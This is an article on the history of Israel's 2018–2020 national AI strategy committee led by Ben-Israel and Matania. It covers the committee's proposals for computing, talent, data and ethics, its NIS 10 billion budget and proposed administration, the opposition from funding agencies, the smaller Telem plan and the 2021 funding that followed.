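# Israel's National Initiative for Secured Intelligent Systems: the Ben-Israel and Matania committee on AI strategy

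## How the committee was formed and who served on it, 2018 to 2019

The National Initiative for Secured Intelligent Systems (the Initiative) was an expert committee that drafted a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) in Israel. In 2018, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania, who had shaped the country's cybersecurity programme, to lead it. About 300 volunteers worked on the Initiative. The committee's report, published in September 2020, proposed a plan that would have cost 10 billion new Israeli shekels (NIS). The State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of the country's preparedness for AI, found that the government never voted on the plan and that no authorised government forum discussed it.

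### The mandate

In their report, Ben-Israel and Matania trace the Initiative to a brainstorming session that Netanyahu held on 20 February 2018. The mandate followed on 3 May. Formally it came from the head of the National Security Council (NSC), a body in the Prime Minister's Office, who appointed the two men on the prime minister's decision. The full Hebrew text of the audit, State Comptroller of Israel's *ההיערכות הלאומית בתחום הבינה המלאכותית* (2024), describes the task as a plan to strengthen scientific and technological resilience as a central part of national security. The plan was to put Israel among the world's five leading countries in a group of core technologies:

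- AI and data science
- autonomous systems, sensors and the Internet of Things (everyday objects that exchange data over a network)
- networked intelligence, meaning the skill of gathering scattered pieces of information and linking them so that people can understand a process
- computing infrastructure and quantum technologies

The co-chairs called this whole family of technologies "intelligent systems", so the plan also had teams on robotics and sensors, although the press usually described it as an AI plan. Ben-Israel (2021) recalled in *Artificial Intelligence is the Key to Economic Recovery* that the deadline was five years. Counting from the mandate, that meant 2023.

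The security framing was partly tactical. Ben-Israel gave an interview to the business newspaper Globes in August 2018, published as *We'll make Israel one of world's AI leaders*. The interviewer understood the immediate aim as getting the mission defined as supremely important to defence, so that it would be harder to obstruct. Ben-Israel also had a substantive argument, which was that army units were already working on AI and that a technology that finds a terrorist in a mass of data can find a disease in the same way. The word "secured" in the initiative's title came from him. He expected people to depend more on computers as AI improved, and he thought Israel could sell systems, such as self-driving cars, that resisted cyberattack better than its competitors' did.

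Ben-Israel did not want the defence budget to fund the whole effort, though. During the cyber programme, the finance ministry had proposed starting with security and letting civilians benefit later. He objected that defence work stays classified, so its results might reach civilian industry only after 20 years.

The co-chairs date the launch to July 2018, but Ben-Israel's 2021 article gives June. He was still collecting volunteers when he spoke to Globes in August. A manager at a multinational's development centre phoned during the interview to offer to head a team.

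### The cyber programme as the model

Ben-Israel is a retired major general whose academic fields are mathematics, physics and philosophy. From 1998 to 2002 he headed the defence ministry's research directorate, which develops weapons and military technology, and by 2018 he was running a cyber research centre at Tel Aviv University. Matania had headed the National Cyber Bureau, an agency created as a result of the earlier plan. According to Globes' 2026 article *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan*, Netanyahu turned to them again because they had already proved themselves with that plan.

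The cyber work began in 2010. In May 2011 Netanyahu received a special report by Israel's Ministry of Science and Technology, *המיזם הקיברנטי הלאומי* (2011), or "The National Cyber Initiative", which Ben-Israel's workshop at Tel Aviv University had helped to write. The government adopted the plan that year, and the National Cyber Bureau opened on 1 January 2012. A separate authority for cyber defence followed three years later, and at the start of 2018 the government merged the two into the National Cyber Directorate.

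Ben-Israel's recollection of the approval process helps to explain how he approached AI. He told Globes that ministers approved most of the 13 sections sent to the government in the first discussion, and that only the budget needed another. "We got everything in the end," he said. He had joked to the prime minister that the decision was hardly necessary, because the agencies already knew what they had to do.

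The formula was for one central body to bring together the defence establishment, universities, schools, ministries and companies so that each contributed to the others and benefited in return. Ben-Israel thought Israel could combine these parts faster than a large country could, although he did not think it led the world in most of them separately. His reason was that Israel's technology companies were close together and the people in them knew one another, whereas in the United States, Silicon Valley and Boston are on opposite sides of the country.

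The Israeli cyber industry certainly grew large, but it is unclear how much the programme contributed. Globes' *Israel's national AI plan unveiled*, from November 2019, put the cost of the whole programme at NIS 2.5 billion. It put Israel's share of the world's investment in commercial cyber research and development at 18%, and its share of cyber exports at 10%. Ben-Israel's article gives close to 30% of business investment in 2019 and between 5% and 10% of exports. The two sets of figures don't match, and neither separates the programme's effect from growth that would have happened anyway. Ben-Israel himself was modest about the programme's effect, saying in 2018 that Israel's high-tech ecosystem had existed for 30 years and that the planners "just took it and tilted it a little" towards cyber.

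The interviewer pressed Ben-Israel on whether the same formula would work for AI. Few politicians had been thinking about cybersecurity in 2010, but by 2018, by his count, 20 other countries had noticed AI. He replied that awareness mattered less than organisation, but conceded that Israel was behind. It had strengths where AI met cybersecurity, and many simple machine-learning applications, which he called "a misleading façade". He thought that developing core AI technologies took resources on a national scale, which only companies like Facebook, Intel, IBM and Alibaba could supply privately, so the state would have to build the infrastructure.

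Another difference between AI and cybersecurity, which Ben-Israel raised in 2021 as a point in AI's favour, is that AI affects medicine, transport, retail and nearly every other part of life, while cybersecurity is a fairly narrow field. This makes AI's potential benefits larger, but it also means that a central body for AI has to coordinate many more ministries, each with its own budget and views.

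### The public bodies involved

Israel divides public money for research among several institutions, and the Initiative needed all of them.

The Planning and Budgeting Committee funds the universities. It is part of the Council for Higher Education, a statutory body meant to keep politics out of academic life, although the education minister appoints the committee's seven members. The Israel Innovation Authority funds research and development in industry. It became an independent authority in 2016, replacing the economy ministry's office of the chief scientist. The defence ministry's directorate, which Ben-Israel once headed, is responsible for military research.

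These bodies meet in TELEM, a voluntary forum that the president of the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities set up in 1997. An academic chairs it, and the science ministry and the finance ministry's budget department also have seats. The forum examines proposals for national research infrastructure that several members could use, then recommends who should run the infrastructure and how to split its cost among the members' budgets. TELEM thus did, on a small scale and by consent, part of what the Initiative wanted a central body to do.

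Ben-Israel told Globes in August 2018 that the steering committee would include himself, Matania, and the heads of the Planning and Budgeting Committee, the Innovation Authority and the defence research directorate. Those three heads also sat in TELEM. The remaining seat was for Daniel Hershkowitz, who chaired the National Council for Research and Development.

### The sub-teams

At that stage Ben-Israel was planning a committee of 80 specialists, divided into 10 to 15 groups of five to ten. An integration committee under the steering committee would connect the groups' conclusions. He wanted answers about organisation as well as technology: whether AI needed an administration with a budget or a set of regulators, what regulation to write, and how to include the defence ministry.

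The Initiative kept the layered design and outgrew the numbers. The co-chairs arranged the work along three axes, which they called technology, applications and cross-sectoral issues. Sub-teams of volunteers wrote a report on each subject, and an integration forum brought their findings together. The participant list in Part II of the report has these heads:

| Subject of the sub-team | Head |
|---|---|
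| Artificial intelligence | Globerson |
| Robotics | Bortman |
| Sensors | Oster |
| Distributed intelligence | Rosenberg |
| Computing and quantum technologies | Berry |
| Research centres | Blumberg |
| Cybersecurity | Zack |
| Ethics | Nahon |
| Industry and academia | Appelbaum |
| Government | Sharvit |
| Health | Barbash |
| Agriculture | Assouline |
| Transport | Sverdlov |
| Security | Dagan |
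| Financial technology | Tsiddon |

The top five rows follow the core technologies in the mandate almost item by item, but the applications changed more. In August 2018 Ben-Israel said that Israel could focus on no more than three or four areas, and he had chosen finance, health, transport and industry, by which he meant robotics and the Internet of Things. Agriculture was not among them, but by November 2019 the draft described it as the most promising field, according to Globes, partly because privacy rules restrict research on plants much less than research on patients.

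Several of the team heads held, or later took, positions relevant to what happened to the plan. Ami Appelbaum, who led the team on industry and academia, chaired the Innovation Authority and was chief scientist at the economy ministry, so he was one of the officials who would have to carry out his team's advice. Orna Berry later chaired the Telem Committee, whose smaller plan the government partly funded. Omer Dagan, a reserve brigadier general, was a member of the committee that Netanyahu convened in 2025 to write another AI plan, according to JNS's *Netanyahu launches national AI strategy committee*. Yaakov Nagel, who chaired the 2025 committee, is also on the Initiative's list of participants.

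Sources differ on the number of sub-teams. Part I of the report, which contains the co-chairs' strategy, gives 14, as does the State Comptroller. Part II contains 15 reports, and Globes counted 15 subcommittees in November 2019. Fifteen is the better figure because it matches both the reports and the list of heads. The co-chairs may have added or split a team after drafting Part I, but this is a guess. Globes and Ben-Israel both put the membership at about 300, and the Comptroller says "hundreds". That averages about 20 people per team, at least twice the size Ben-Israel first planned.

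The members were volunteers from government ministries, the Israel Defense Forces and the wider defence establishment, universities, and technology companies. Including companies created a potential conflict of interest, because a firm that advises the state on what to buy may also want to sell it. When Globes asked about Intel, Ben-Israel answered that this was a state committee, that conflict-of-interest laws applied, and that some people might attend only discussions where no conflict could arise. He added that "these things are being settled on the fly". There was some reason for concern, because the 2019 draft recommended a tender for a national AI cloud and Globes named Intel among the likely participants.

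Ben-Israel and Matania alone were responsible for the conclusions, so they could write a single strategy without getting 300 people to agree on the wording. It also meant that officials who had spent months on a sub-team had not committed their ministries to anything.

### From draft to publication

Most of the sub-teams had finished by early 2019, well within a year of the launch. According to the State Comptroller, the co-chairs presented a draft to Netanyahu in May 2019. Progress then slowed. Israel held three general elections between April 2019 and March 2020, and for much of that time it had no settled government to receive a plan.

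Parts of the draft became public in November 2019 at a conference at Tel Aviv University. The co-chairs were planning to submit their recommendations in January 2020, "if there is a government at that time", as Globes put it. They gave the final draft to the head of the NSC in December 2019. Two months later, while the draft was still unpublished, the chairman of TELEM appointed Berry's committee to examine whether the state should intervene to speed up AI and data science.

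The report went to the prime minister and the public in September 2020, about 16 months after Netanyahu had seen the draft. Tel Aviv University's *The National Initiative For Secured Intelligent Systems* lists it as a special report to the prime minister, in English and Hebrew, with Lihie Friedman as coordinator. In a letter to Netanyahu that month, Ben-Israel and Matania wrote that Israel could lead the world in AI only if the government treated the field as critical to the country's future, budgeted for it accordingly, and created a dedicated administration to run the strategy.

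## What the report recommended on computing, talent, data and regulation

The co-chairs began by contrasting Israel's AI companies, which were doing well, with the public infrastructure and policy around them, which lagged. *Harnessing Innovation* (Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman, 2020), a paper for a Council of Europe committee on AI, reported about 1,400 AI companies in Israel, of which 1,024 were startups. Investment in Israeli AI projects rose from $305 million in 2011 to $4 billion in 2019, when it made up 42% of all investment in the country's high-tech sector. Only the United States and China had more AI startups, and no country had more AI companies per head.

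The weaknesses showed up in an index of 54 countries that Tortoise Media, a British news company, published in December 2019. Israel came 36th for infrastructure, a category that ran from electricity and internet access to supercomputers. It came 50th for operating environment, which covered regulation and public opinion, and 46th for government strategy.

Both parts of this diagnosis need qualification. The government strategy ranking depended partly on whether a state had published a plan and committed money to it, so adopting the Initiative's report would have raised Israel's position even before the state bought any computing equipment. The count of startups doesn't separate firms that invent new methods from firms that apply existing ones, a weakness Ben-Israel had conceded in 2018.

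The co-chairs arranged their plan in three layers. The base, which they called critical infrastructures, consisted of computing, talent and data. The second layer was cybersecurity and regulation, and the third was cooperation between universities and companies, the use of AI in government, and projects in particular sectors. The budget of NIS 10 billion was to cover five years.

### Computing

The plan called for two main facilities inside Israel, each with a civilian part and a defence part. One was a local cloud, meaning data centres that provide computing power and storage to many users over a network, on demand. The other was a centre for high-performance computing (HPC), which uses supercomputers. A supercomputer links thousands of processors so closely that they can work on a single problem together, and it needs specialist staff. The plan also covered quantum computing.

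Israeli researchers could already rent computing from American companies, so the co-chairs had to explain why the state should pay for its own. They gave three reasons:

- In an emergency, Israel might lose its connection to servers abroad.
- A foreign government or supplier might cut Israel off through an embargo or a boycott.
- Israel would keep control of sensitive data.

The second reason is only partly valid, because Israel would still have had to import much of the hardware, and a supplier that refused to rent out computing could also refuse to sell parts. A local machine would at least keep running on the parts it had. Control of data depends on who operates a data centre as well as where it is, because a foreign operator must still obey its own country's laws. This mattered because the 2019 draft had proposed a tender in which multinationals were likely to compete.

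According to Part II of the report, a supercomputer with 88,000 cores (the units within processors that carry out calculations) would cost about NIS 1.08 billion over five years. The local cloud would cost about NIS 240 million a year. Cloud services would cost another NIS 0.86 billion. Part II gives a five-year total of "about 1 billion" for the local cloud, but five years at NIS 240 million comes to NIS 1.2 billion. Lower spending in the first year might explain the difference, though this is a guess. If the higher figure is right and the three items don't overlap, computing would cost about NIS 3.1 billion, nearly a third of the whole plan.

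The supercomputer was meant to place about 20th on the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest machines. Operators would be able to upgrade 20% of its parts each year. This was sensible, because a supercomputer without upgrades drops in the ranking as other countries install newer ones. At that rate, the operators could replace the whole machine over five years without buying a new one outright.

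A high place on the Top500 was only a rough guide to how useful the machine would be for AI. The ranking measures how fast a computer solves a very large set of linear equations using high-precision arithmetic, a reasonable test for weather forecasting or physics simulations. Training a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, takes a huge number of simple multiplications that need much less precision. By 2020 developers did this mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of small calculations at once. Microsoft announced in May 2020 that it had built a machine for OpenAI with 285,000 ordinary processor cores and 10,000 GPUs.

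GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in the same month, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. If all 88,000 Israeli cores were ordinary processor cores and each sustained 50 billion useful operations a second, which is a generous assumption, together they would perform 4.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. By this rough calculation, training GPT-3 would occupy the entire machine for more than two years. Training would take much less time if a good part of the budget were spent on GPUs instead.

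The proposed computer would have been far more useful for smaller models. In 2020 a university group could train a network to read medical scans on a few GPUs in days or weeks, and a national centre could have run many such jobs at once. It could also have prepared large datasets and run simulations for chemists and engineers. It would have helped many Israeli researchers, though it would not have put any of them level with the biggest American laboratories. The Nagel Committee's 2025 plan asked for 60,000 GPUs, according to CTech's *Nagel Committee submits AI report to Netanyahu*.

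### Talent and research

Israeli computer scientists did well internationally, but the co-chairs thought Israel's universities made it hard to recruit and keep them. Their recommendations ranged from primary school to university faculty. Schools would teach AI, and children would learn data literacy, or how to read and question data, from primary school onwards. Universities would offer degrees in AI and require students to take courses in it. The co-chairs also wanted four to six new research centres.

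These measures would have taken effect at very different speeds. A child who started school in 2021 would not enter the labour market until well into the 2030s, long after the five-year plan had ended. Universities could produce graduates within the period, but only if they had enough lecturers, and companies were hiring lecturers away.

The co-chairs proposed letting professors work in both academia and industry. In the report's example, a researcher spends 20% of the working week at the university and 80% in industry. The university keeps a connection to someone it could not otherwise afford, and students learn from someone who works with the latest systems. But five such professors provide only as many hours as one full-time colleague, and it is difficult to supervise doctoral students in one day a week. The arrangement therefore suits a department that already has a core of full-time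 staff better than one that is short of them.

The second incentive would let researchers keep up to 80% of the intellectual property rights and royalties from a discovery, with 15% going to the university and 5% to the department.

Giving researchers 80% of royalties would have cost the government very little, since the universities would have given up the income. It would have rewarded only researchers whose work earned royalties. Much of the most influential machine learning research appears in open publications and free software, which earn no royalties, and companies competed for its authors mainly through salaries. The 80% share was therefore most attractive to researchers who already had a product in mind. For others, permission to earn an industry salary while keeping a university post was probably worth more.

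### Data and the flagship projects

The co-chairs recommended opening government data to researchers and companies, with national infrastructure to manage it. Israeli public bodies held a large number of examples that machine-learning systems could learn from.

Ben-Israel and colleagues describe an existing precedent in health, the Ministry of Health's TIMNA platform, which gives outside researchers controlled access to health data. They acknowledge that the government had not yet set a general policy for balancing the demand for data against legal and ethical limits. Officials on each project had to work out that balance with government lawyers.

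The co-chairs wanted the state to examine homomorphic encryption as a way of easing the conflict. Ordinary encryption scrambles data, which must be unscrambled before anyone can use it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on the data while it is still scrambled. Suppose a hospital wants an outside company to work out its patients' average blood pressure. The hospital encrypts each reading and sends it to the company, which adds the readings together without being able to read any of them and returns an encrypted total. The hospital, which has the only key, then unscrambles the total and divides it by the number of patients.

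In 2020 the method was often thousands of times slower than the same calculation on plain data, which ruled it out for training large models. It also protects data only from whoever does the calculation. Someone still has to decide which calculations to allow and whether patients should have a say, and a published result can sometimes reveal facts about individuals.

The plan's top layer included flagship projects to apply AI to national problems. Israel's population was growing by 1.9% a year, compared with an average of 0.54% in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and over 40% of Israelis lived on less than 7% of the land. Ben-Israel and colleagues argue that this growth and crowding put unusual pressure on public services, above all health and transport.

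For the health project, hospitals, research institutes and the health funds that insure Israelis would have to share their data. Health had 188 Israeli AI startups, more than any other field, so there were companies ready to use the data. In agriculture, researchers could work with data on crops and soil. The transport project would use intelligent traffic lights to reduce congestion in the centre of the country. An emergency command system would help the authorities direct their response.

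The traffic lights seem the easiest of these to evaluate, since a city can measure journey times before and after installing them. A command system is much harder because real emergencies are rare and differ from one another.

### Security and ethics

In keeping with the word "secured" in the title, the co-chairs wanted cyber protection built into all AI systems from the start. They also saw a danger that, even without an attacker, people might lose some of their control over systems that alter themselves. A system that keeps learning after its release may come to behave in ways that nobody tested, so someone has to keep checking it after release as well as before.

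Karine Nahon's sub-team on ethics and regulation drew up six principles:

- fairness
- accountability, which includes being able to explain a system's decisions and making someone responsible for them
- respect for human rights, including bodily integrity, privacy, autonomy, and civil and political rights
- cyber and data protection
- safety
- a competitive market

The sub-team drew on the European Union's ethical framework and on France's AI strategy. The last principle, competition, is the most distinctive, as it is not among the seven requirements in the EU's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI. It was a reasonable addition for a country with a thousand AI startups, many of which could lose out if a few large companies controlled data and computing.

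The main report's guiding idea on regulation was "the minimum ethical and regulatory framework necessary" to allow innovation and keep Israel among the leaders. The sub-team wanted Israeli rules to match international ones, which would help companies that sold mainly abroad. It recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets a company try out a product under supervision before the full rules apply. Developers would regulate themselves where appropriate, and regulators would keep reviewing their policies as the technology changed. The sub-team also wanted the privacy and competition authorities to play a prominent part, with ministries coordinating their work.

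Part II has a tool for deciding how much regulation an application needs, in which the user first assesses the risk of a particular activity and then matches the regulatory approach to it. For example, a program that recommends films might need only the developer's own standards, while one that helps to decide who receives a disability benefit would need binding rules and outside checks. This is more precise than a general promise of light regulation, because it allows strict rules where the harm could be serious. But the result depends heavily on who assesses the risk, since a company assessing its own product has a reason to find the risk low.

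The sub-team's frequency map, meant for developers, divides the making of an AI system into steps and marks where ethical problems tend to arise. For instance, a fairness problem may begin when a team collects data that leaves out part of the population.

### The criticism about citizens and privacy

In 2022, an academic critic accepted that the ethics work was detailed but argued that the plan put the nation's strength ahead of its citizens. The EU's guidelines started from human welfare and the common good. The French strategy proposed a broad public forum where people could decide democratically which forms of AI were acceptable. The Israeli committee borrowed from both documents but left these parts out. It wrote that AI needed public trust because people would avoid tools they did not trust, but proposed no way for citizens to question a system or influence how the state used it.

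The Initiative's membership supports this objection. Ben-Israel and colleagues do not list patients among the participating groups, although patients' records would be used to train the health systems.

The critic also complained that the main report treated privacy as an obstacle. In discussing health, the co-chairs called for urgently removing "privacy, regulatory and bureaucratic burdens" on data sharing. They listed privacy itself as a burden, though a generous reading is that they meant slow paperwork, which can hold up research without protecting anyone. Similar views were common in Israeli technology circles. Amnon Shashua, co-founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, had said in 2018 that privacy was not that important for a small country whose survival depended on technology.

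The ethics sub-team treated privacy as a human right and wanted the privacy authority to examine what AI systems do with personal data. Public bodies that control data would have to consider privacy as well as the room for innovation. Israeli law already gave citizens some protection. Ben-Israel and colleagues point out that government AI projects had to respect constitutional rights to privacy and equal treatment, and to meet public bodies' ordinary duties of transparency and fairness.

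These safeguards rely on officials, lawyers and regulators, so they address the complaint about privacy better than the one about participation. The two parts of the report also conflict on health data. The co-chairs wanted barriers removed quickly, while the sub-team wanted a regulator to review the matter first.

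## The proposed budget and administration, and why the government did not adopt them

Sharing health data, like much of the plan, would have required several ministries to agree. The co-chairs wanted a new administration in the Prime Minister's Office to coordinate the ministries, and NIS 10 billion to pay for the work. The agencies that already funded Israeli research objected mainly to the new administration, and the government never decided on either request.

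### The budget

The NIS 10 billion would have covered 2021 to 2025, at NIS 2 billion a year. At the time, the government was spending about NIS 10 billion a year on civilian research and development. According to the State Comptroller of Israel, the co-chairs wanted to redirect NIS 1 billion a year of that to AI and add NIS 1 billion a year in new money. The combined sum equalled 20% of the existing budget, but AI's share would have been about 18% because the new money would have raised the total to NIS 11 billion. Other fields would have lost up to NIS 1 billion a year, or less if some of the redirected money was already going to AI.

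The final figure was at the top of the draft's range, which Globes reported in November 2019 as NIS 1 billion to NIS 2 billion a year, or 10% to 20% of the government's civilian research spending. Globes put Israel's total public and private spending on technological research at about NIS 60 billion a year. Even NIS 2 billion was only about 3% of that, so the co-chairs were relying on companies for most of the spending. They thought the state's share would pay for infrastructure that would lead businesses to invest more.

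Ben-Israel expected the plan to pay for itself, as he believed the cyber programme had. Globes added that the return would be huge even if Israel won only 1% of the world market for AI. But the size of the market doesn't show that public money would help Israel win a share of it, and private investors were already funding Israeli AI companies.

The Planning and Budgeting Committee, the Innovation Authority and the science ministry already distributed the civilian research budget. Under the plan, each would have continued to manage research money in proportion to its existing share, but in coordination with the proposed administration, which would have managed the programme's overall budget. The agencies would therefore have kept the redirected money but lost some freedom to choose what to spend it on. The new money depended on the finance ministry, which would have had to fit it into the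 state budget.

### The proposed administration

The administration would have connected the work of ministries with that of the private sector, drawn up a common government policy, advised ministers and led Israel's international relations on AI. The co-chairs wanted a professional staff who understood both the technology and its strategic uses. A committee of five people from outside the government would have advised the administration.

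The co-chairs cited Singapore as a model. Its national programme, AI Singapore, started in 2017 under a research foundation in the prime minister's office. According to the State Comptroller of Israel, Singapore rose from tenth to third in Tortoise's AI index between 2020 and 2024, while Israel fell from fifth to ninth. This is only weak evidence for a central body, since having a strategy itself raises a country's score in the index. The same party had also governed Singapore since 1959, a political advantage that Israel could not copy. The strength of an office under the prime minister depends on the prime minister's own, and from 2019 Israel often had a caretaker in the post.

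Most of the volunteers on the Initiative's sub-team on government saw no need for a new body. The co-chairs overruled them because they thought agencies spending separately, with nobody looking at the whole field, would waste money and fail to build links between universities, companies and the defence establishment. They warned that if the government decided against the administration, it should think hard before spending any more on AI, because the investment might be futile.

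That warning seems too strong. Scholarships train students whether or not a central office coordinates them, and a university can use a supercomputer that another agency bought. Central coordination matters much more for tasks such as opening health records, where the health ministry, the hospitals and the privacy regulator all have to act. The warning was also tactically risky because it gave opponents of the proposed administration a reason to refuse the money too.

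### The letter of November 2019

Three senior officials protested to the co-chairs within days of the draft becoming public. Globes' *Critics slam draft national AI plan*, from 24 November 2019, names them as Yaffa Zilbershats, chair of the Planning and Budgeting Committee; Ami Appelbaum, chair of the Innovation Authority; and Asaf Wassercug, the finance ministry's deputy budget director. Together they had influence over all of the money, because Zilbershats and Appelbaum led two of the three bodies that would have to redirect existing funds, and Wassercug's department would have to supply the new funds.

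They complained first about procedure. They wrote that they sat on the Initiative's steering committee and "were amazed" to learn of its recommendations from the press, before anyone had sent them the draft and before the steering committee had discussed it fully. Two of them were more involved in the work than this suggests. Appelbaum headed the sub-team on industry and academia, and Zilbershats appears in the report's list of participants. The Innovation Authority had also helped run the conference where the co-chairs presented parts of the draft. But helping with a sub-team gave neither a say in the overall plan, because the co-chairs had reserved the conclusions for themselves. The complaint was fair, and the co-chairs had antagonised people whose cooperation they needed.

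The officials also asked why the state had to intervene at all in a booming industry. They counted more than 2,000 AI startups and expected investment of over $1 billion in 2019. The co-chairs agreed that the industry was booming, but their figures were 1,024 startups and $4 billion.

The officials thought the state should act only where there was a market failure, meaning that private firms on their own would supply too little of something useful. The only such failure they saw was a shortage of skilled people. They also wanted the government to open its databases to AI researchers, and expected that problems such as hospital queues would then be solved "in any case". They particularly disliked the draft's emphasis on agriculture.

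In the published report, the co-chairs argued that the state should do more than correct market failures. They regarded AI as infrastructure that Israel's security and the rest of its high-tech industry would depend on, so they thought the government should help build it even where companies were doing well.

The two positions were closer than they sound. Economists treat defence and basic research as standard cases of market failure, because a company that paid for them could not charge everyone who benefited. The supercomputer, the research centres and the shared data would mostly pass the officials' own test. The agriculture project is harder to defend this way, since a firm that can detect plant disease can sell its service to farmers. But the officials were too optimistic about hospital queues. A startup with good data can write a better scheduling program, but waiting times will not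 fall until hospitals change how they book appointments.

The proposed administration drew the sharpest criticism. Opponents who spoke to Globes called it "a great error", arguing that TELEM already brought the agencies together and had proved itself in promoting quantum technologies. According to the letter, as quoted in Globes, even cybersecurity had not needed a central body. The officials predicted that a new body would only "get into conflicts with the government agencies".

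Quantum technology was a poor example. TELEM's quantum committee, which Orna Berry also led, dated its recommendations March 2019, and by the officials' own account they were still awaiting approval eight months later. The sums were also far smaller than those for AI. TELEM had shown that its members could agree on a plan, which is easier than carrying out a large one. As a voluntary forum, it cannot order a slow member to act. The State Comptroller of Israel later noted that the structure responsible for the government's AI programme still had no authority over budgets.

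The prediction of conflict has proved more accurate. After the government created a central AI body in 2025–26, Globes reported that the new body and the Innovation Authority were pursuing quantum computers without coordinating with each other.

Ben-Israel replied to the letter, saying that the report was a draft and remained under discussion. The published version still called for the administration.

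### How approval stalled

Netanyahu saw the draft in May 2019, a month after an election that left him unable to form a coalition. Ben-Israel later recalled the prime minister's reply as "wait another month, I'll win the elections". Netanyahu told the co-chairs that nothing would come of approving the plan without a budget.

He had a point, because when Israel has no approved state budget, the government can spend each month only up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget. It can keep existing programmes running but has little room for new ones. Parliament passed the 2019 budget in March 2018 and did not pass another until November 2021, so for most of that time there was no obvious source for the extra NIS 1 billion a year. The wait was also much longer than a month, because Netanyahu did not form a government until May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. When the co-chairs published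 the report that September, they blamed the elections and the pandemic for the delay.

The plan also had a legal problem. In May 2019 lawyers in the Prime Minister's Office advised that the Initiative could not continue under that office's auspices. The State Comptroller of Israel cites NSC documents that mention legal difficulties in approving "many candidates" to carry out the work. The participation of people from technology companies, with the conflicts of interest this could create, is one possible reason. The NSC did not want to lose what the volunteers had done, so it settled on a way round the problem:

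1. The co-chairs would finish the report as a private, academic project and present it to Netanyahu and the head of the NSC as non-binding advice.
2. Netanyahu would instruct the NSC to examine the advice, taking the lawyers' reservations into account.
3. The NSC would turn the results into a draft decision for the government or the cabinet to discuss.

This arrangement weakened the plan's standing. The original mandate had described the co-chairs' conclusions as the basis for a government decision, but they were now private recommendations that could reach ministers only if the NSC did further work on them.

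The NSC never brought that work to the government. The Comptroller found that the recommendations did not reach any forum with authority to decide on them, although every ministry received a copy of the report. The Comptroller held the head of the NSC responsible, saying that he should have seen the process through to a government discussion once the state had asked experts for a plan to base a decision on.

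There are three explanations for why the government did not adopt the plan: the elections, the agencies' resistance and the NSC's inaction. Globes favours the elections, describing a plan that was ready in 2019 and then failed because of political upheaval. The elections explain the delay well, but not the silence after publication. Netanyahu was prime minister in September 2020 and had commissioned the report himself. His government could have discussed the plan without a budget, or adopted it in principle and left the money for later.

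The agencies' resistance helps explain why nobody revived the plan. TELEM had appointed its own committee seven months before the Initiative's report came out, so ministers who wanted to act on AI would soon have a cheaper option from a forum the agencies preferred. However, the Comptroller attributes the NSC's failure to administrative delays and does not mention pressure from the agencies.

The NSC's inaction is the best documented of the three causes, but it shows where the plan stopped more clearly than why. The NSC works for the prime minister, and under the May 2019 arrangement he had to give it the task. If Netanyahu had pressed for a discussion, he would probably have got one. Most likely, the elections took up the period when he was most interested in the plan. By the autumn of 2020 he had a pandemic to deal with, no state budget and a plan that the funding agencies opposed.

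### The Telem Committee's smaller plan

Shimon Ullman, the head of TELEM, appointed the Telem Committee under Berry, according to *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee*, an analysis by the Israeli security think tank INSS. Berry was a former government chief scientist, and her committee started in February 2020. It had to determine whether the government needed to intervene at all, the question that the three officials had accused Ben-Israel and Matania of leaving open.

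The committee reported in December 2020 that a national programme was critically needed, and called this conclusion "unequivocal". The officials' own institutions belonged to TELEM, so the conclusion left them with little argument against intervention. They still disagreed about how much to spend and who should be in charge.

The committee wanted NIS 5.265 billion over five years, about half of what the Initiative had asked for. The TELEM Forum gives this breakdown:

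| Use | NIS billion |
|---|---|
| Universities | 1.15 |
| Industry | 1.09 |
| Defence | 1.08 |
| Supercomputer | 1.08 |
| Cloud services | 0.86 |

The amounts for the supercomputer and cloud services match those in Part II of the Initiative's report. Berry led the work on computing both times, and her committee credited the earlier sub-team. Her committee left out the separate local cloud and planned instead to buy cloud services from companies that were going to build data centres in Israel.

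The committee also kept the Initiative's emphasis on talent and worked out the costs. About 1,000 master's and doctoral students would receive scholarships of NIS 100,000 a year each. Universities would receive 30 grants a year, of up to $150,000 each, to renew computing equipment, and three grants a year of $1 million for leading researchers. Israel then had fewer than 70 faculty members in the core fields of AI. If they alone supervised the scholarship students, each would have more than 14, so the scholarships would work only if universities also hired more staff.

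The committee went further than the Initiative on data by proposing that a single government regulator, perhaps the Central Bureau of Statistics, map public data and license its use in research. It also recommended investing in software that could process Hebrew and Arabic, for companies and public services.

The committee left out many other parts of the Initiative's plan. Its mandate covered only AI and data science, so it had no programme for robotics or sensors. It aimed for Israel to lead "where it can" instead of joining the world's top five. It dropped the flagship projects in agriculture and transport. At the finance ministry's request, it examined how to use AI in health, education and employment, but it left most of the cost to the ministries concerned. Its list of ethical principles included transparency, explainability, privacy and cybersecurity, but not the Initiative's separate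 commitments to fairness, safety and a competitive market.

Above all, the committee dropped the proposed central administration in the Prime Minister's Office. It accepted that some body should coordinate the civilian and military work, but it had not yet held a binding discussion with TELEM's members about what that body should be, so it postponed the decision.

The missing state budget also affected Berry's committee, so it agreed a smaller first phase with the finance ministry's budget department, covering supercomputing, language processing and part of the academic programme. Ministers could fund this phase without accepting the rest, whereas Ben-Israel and Matania had tied their budget to a new institution. This difference probably greatly improved the Telem plan's chances. Globes' *Draft national AI plan calls for spending NIS 25b* later reported that Ben-Israel's plan had "completely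 melted away", while the government had partly adopted Berry's.

Ben-Israel seems to have accepted this. In 2020 he had warned that spending on AI without central direction might be futile, but at a conference in 2022 he and Berry both described Israel's lack of a single national strategy as an advantage, and he said it made the country more agile.

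## What the government did instead, 2021 to 2026

### Two instalments of the Telem plan

Naftali Bennett's government took office in June 2021 and funded the first phase of the Telem Committee's plan within two months. Resolution 212, of 1 August 2021, let the finance ministry commit up to NIS 550 million between 2021 and 2023. The money was for training researchers, a national supercomputing centre, software for Hebrew and Arabic, and work on regulation. Under the resolution, the members of TELEM divide these components among themselves, and the innovation minister leads civilian policy on regulation, ethics and data (Israeli government, *Government Resolution No. 212*, official English translation, 2023).

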